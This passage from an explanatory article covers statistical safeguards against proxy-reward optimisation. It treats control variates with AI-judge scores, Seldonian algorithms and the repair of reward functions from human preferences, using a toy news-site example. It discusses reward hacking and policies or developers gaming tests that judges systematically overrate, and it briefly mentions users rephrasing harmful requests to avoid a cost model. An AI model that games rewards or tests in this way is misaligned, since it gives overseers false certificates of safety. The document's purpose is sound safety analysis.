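$$\hat J_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_j\right).$$

The bracket is the difference between two averages of the same score under the same policy, so its expected value is zero. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves for yes-or-no labels that the estimate is unbiased for any weight $\lambda$ fixed in advance. With $\lambda=0$ the site ignores the score, and with $\lambda=1$ it gets the original estimate. The best weight for clicks is about 0.34, which reduces the number of labels to 53.

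The reduction in labels can also be small with an AI judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the preferences of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, matched human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons between chatbot answers. If people and the judge each prefer the first answer half the time, the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed by about 13%, whereas a weight of 1 increases it by 27%.

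The labelled visits must come from the same policy as the unlabelled ones. Under the baseline, clicks overstate true value by 0.06 on average. If the site applied that correction to the policy of always showing Misleading, it would estimate a true return of 2 − 0.06 = 1.94, but the actual return is −1.

### Seldonian algorithms

A site may care about a specific harm more than about average value. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define one or more measures of undesirable behaviour. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For each measure $g$, with positive values counting as unacceptable, a Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

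$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the policy or model that the algorithm returns. The algorithm uses the same kind of held-out test as high-confidence policy improvement, and returning "no solution found" counts as acceptable. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case where the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in the main objective.

The user doesn't have to know what causes the harm. UMass' *AI Safety* page gives the example of a medical researcher who marks the blood sugar records that contain dangerous lows. The algorithm then limits the chance of adopting an insulin policy that makes such lows more frequent.

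Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested this on a simulated patient. An ordinary algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. The ordinary algorithm chose the policy with the best estimated reward, so the penalty did not protect against errors in that estimate.

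On the news site, editors could mark visits where the story lacked what the headline promised, and require that the new policy not increase the share of these visits. Always showing Misleading would then fail the test even if the site continued to maximise clicks. But the guarantee covers only the behaviour the editors define, and Thomas, da Silva and colleagues state that their framework does not address harms its user never considered.

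The constraint can also be a proxy, like the limit on average cost in the language model study by Chittepu and colleagues. They trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, but it could make a passing language model fail. Their limit of zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. An earlier method used extra training terms that pushed costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out.

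Their constraint also applies to the average cost, so many responses with very low costs can offset a few dangerous ones. The guarantee assumes that prompts stay the same after deployment, but they point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

A developer could address the arbitrary zero by having people label a random sample of the finished model's responses as harmful or harmless. The constraint would then limit the share of responses that are harmful, and the cost model could supply the predictions for a prediction-powered estimate of that share.

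### Repairing a proxy with preferences

Labels can also improve the proxy before the final test. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction $g$ from people's preferences:

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as the one already in use. It then fits the correction to all the preferences collected so far and trains again.

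Many corrections to the proxy could explain the same preferences. If the proxy already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the method is designed to leave their rewards unchanged. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's. This suits overly optimistic proxies, which overrate some behaviour and underrate none.

Clicks are such a proxy on the news site. The first policy always shows Misleading, but readers prefer the visits where the baseline shows Informative. The method then lowers the reward for Misleading until it is below the reward for Informative, which doesn't require anyone to establish that Misleading is worth exactly −1. The next policy always shows Informative.

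Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, using a harder layout for the tomato environment. They compared it with learning a reward from preferences alone, with other ways of correcting the proxy, and with the divergence penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. After two rounds of corrections, the method performed much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it matched learning from preferences alone. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every environment, and its policies outperformed the reference policies.

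Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato environments, 1,521 in the insulin environment and 6,241 in the pandemic environment. Learning a correction can take far more human judgement than testing one finished policy.

The method can still work when the proxy is not optimistic. In one test, the proxy penalised the robot for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. The method needed more preferences than before but eventually came close to the best possible return. It did not come close when the initial reward was a random neural network, which contained no information about the task.

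The method can also fail to correct the proxy when it underrates a behaviour. Suppose the site has a fourth headline that readers would value at 2 but that gets only half a click, and the baseline never shows it. The method would reach Informative and make no further corrections, because readers prefer Informative to the baseline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example with this structure. A version of their method that explores more widely has a theoretical guarantee, but they did not use it in the main experiments because it is impractical in large environments.

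They also prove that, under certain assumptions, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least the reference policy's. The theorem requires comparisons between all possible trajectories of the two policies, and error-free preferences that reflect how far the choices in each trajectory fall short of optimal ones. These assumptions imply that even the trained policy's worst trajectory falls no further short than the reference policy's best, and few real comparisons would be that clear-cut.

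A repaired reward can also fail under stronger optimisation. In the insulin environment, performance eventually declined when training continued for much longer than during the repair. A designer using this method should therefore treat the repaired reward as a better way to find candidate policies, and test the final policy on fresh labels.

### Limits of true-reward labels

All of these methods assume that the labels are right on average. Random mistakes only increase the number of labels needed, but systematic mistakes can produce a false certificate. Suppose judges who see only part of a misleading story sometimes rate it 1 instead of −1. If they do this more than 73% of the time, the average label for always showing Misleading exceeds the baseline's 0.46, and collecting more labels makes a false certificate more likely. Prediction-powered inference does not help, because it corrects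 the proxy score towards the judges' average rating.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated their preferences from the true reward, so their experiments cannot show what happens when judges are misled. They did test the effect of random noise in the tomato environment, where doubling the noise reduced performance.

Labels may also come too late. If the true reward is whether a reader still subscribes after a year, a test of 58 readers takes a year, and the audience may have changed by then. The site could predict subscriptions from early behaviour, but the certificate would again depend on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions.

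Trying the new policy may itself be dangerous. The arrhythmia trial showed that two drugs were harmful only because 34 more patients died taking them than taking placebo. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases, a trial of 30,000 cases has an even chance of causing it within the first 700. Stopping the trial after the first such event doesn't help if even one is unacceptable.

For some policies, the site can avoid a trial by labelling old visits. It multiplies each label by $w-1$, where $w$ is the factor by which the new policy changes how often that headline appears. The average of these products estimates the true gain. For the reweighted policy, the sample-size formula based on the normal approximation gives only about 18 labels, but this figure is rough because 18 baseline visits usually include no misleading headline. Like the correlation bounds, this method cannot estimate the value of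 actions that the baseline never takes.

Repeatedly selecting policies by their labeled results makes the labels a target too. If the site tests 20 candidates and wants an overall error rate of 5%, each candidate needs about 124 labels instead of 58 under a Bonferroni correction. Similarly, if an analyst tests after every new label and stops at the first pass, a policy exactly as good as the baseline will eventually pass. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid under this kind of stopping, using AI ratings to guide which cases people label.

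Developers may also tune a system to pass the test, a case that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers for tests that allow no failures. The site can make this harder by choosing at random which visits to label, after the policy has acted. But fresh labels do not remove an error that the judges make every time, so if training rewarded a policy for behavior that the judges overrate, they will overrate it in the final test too.
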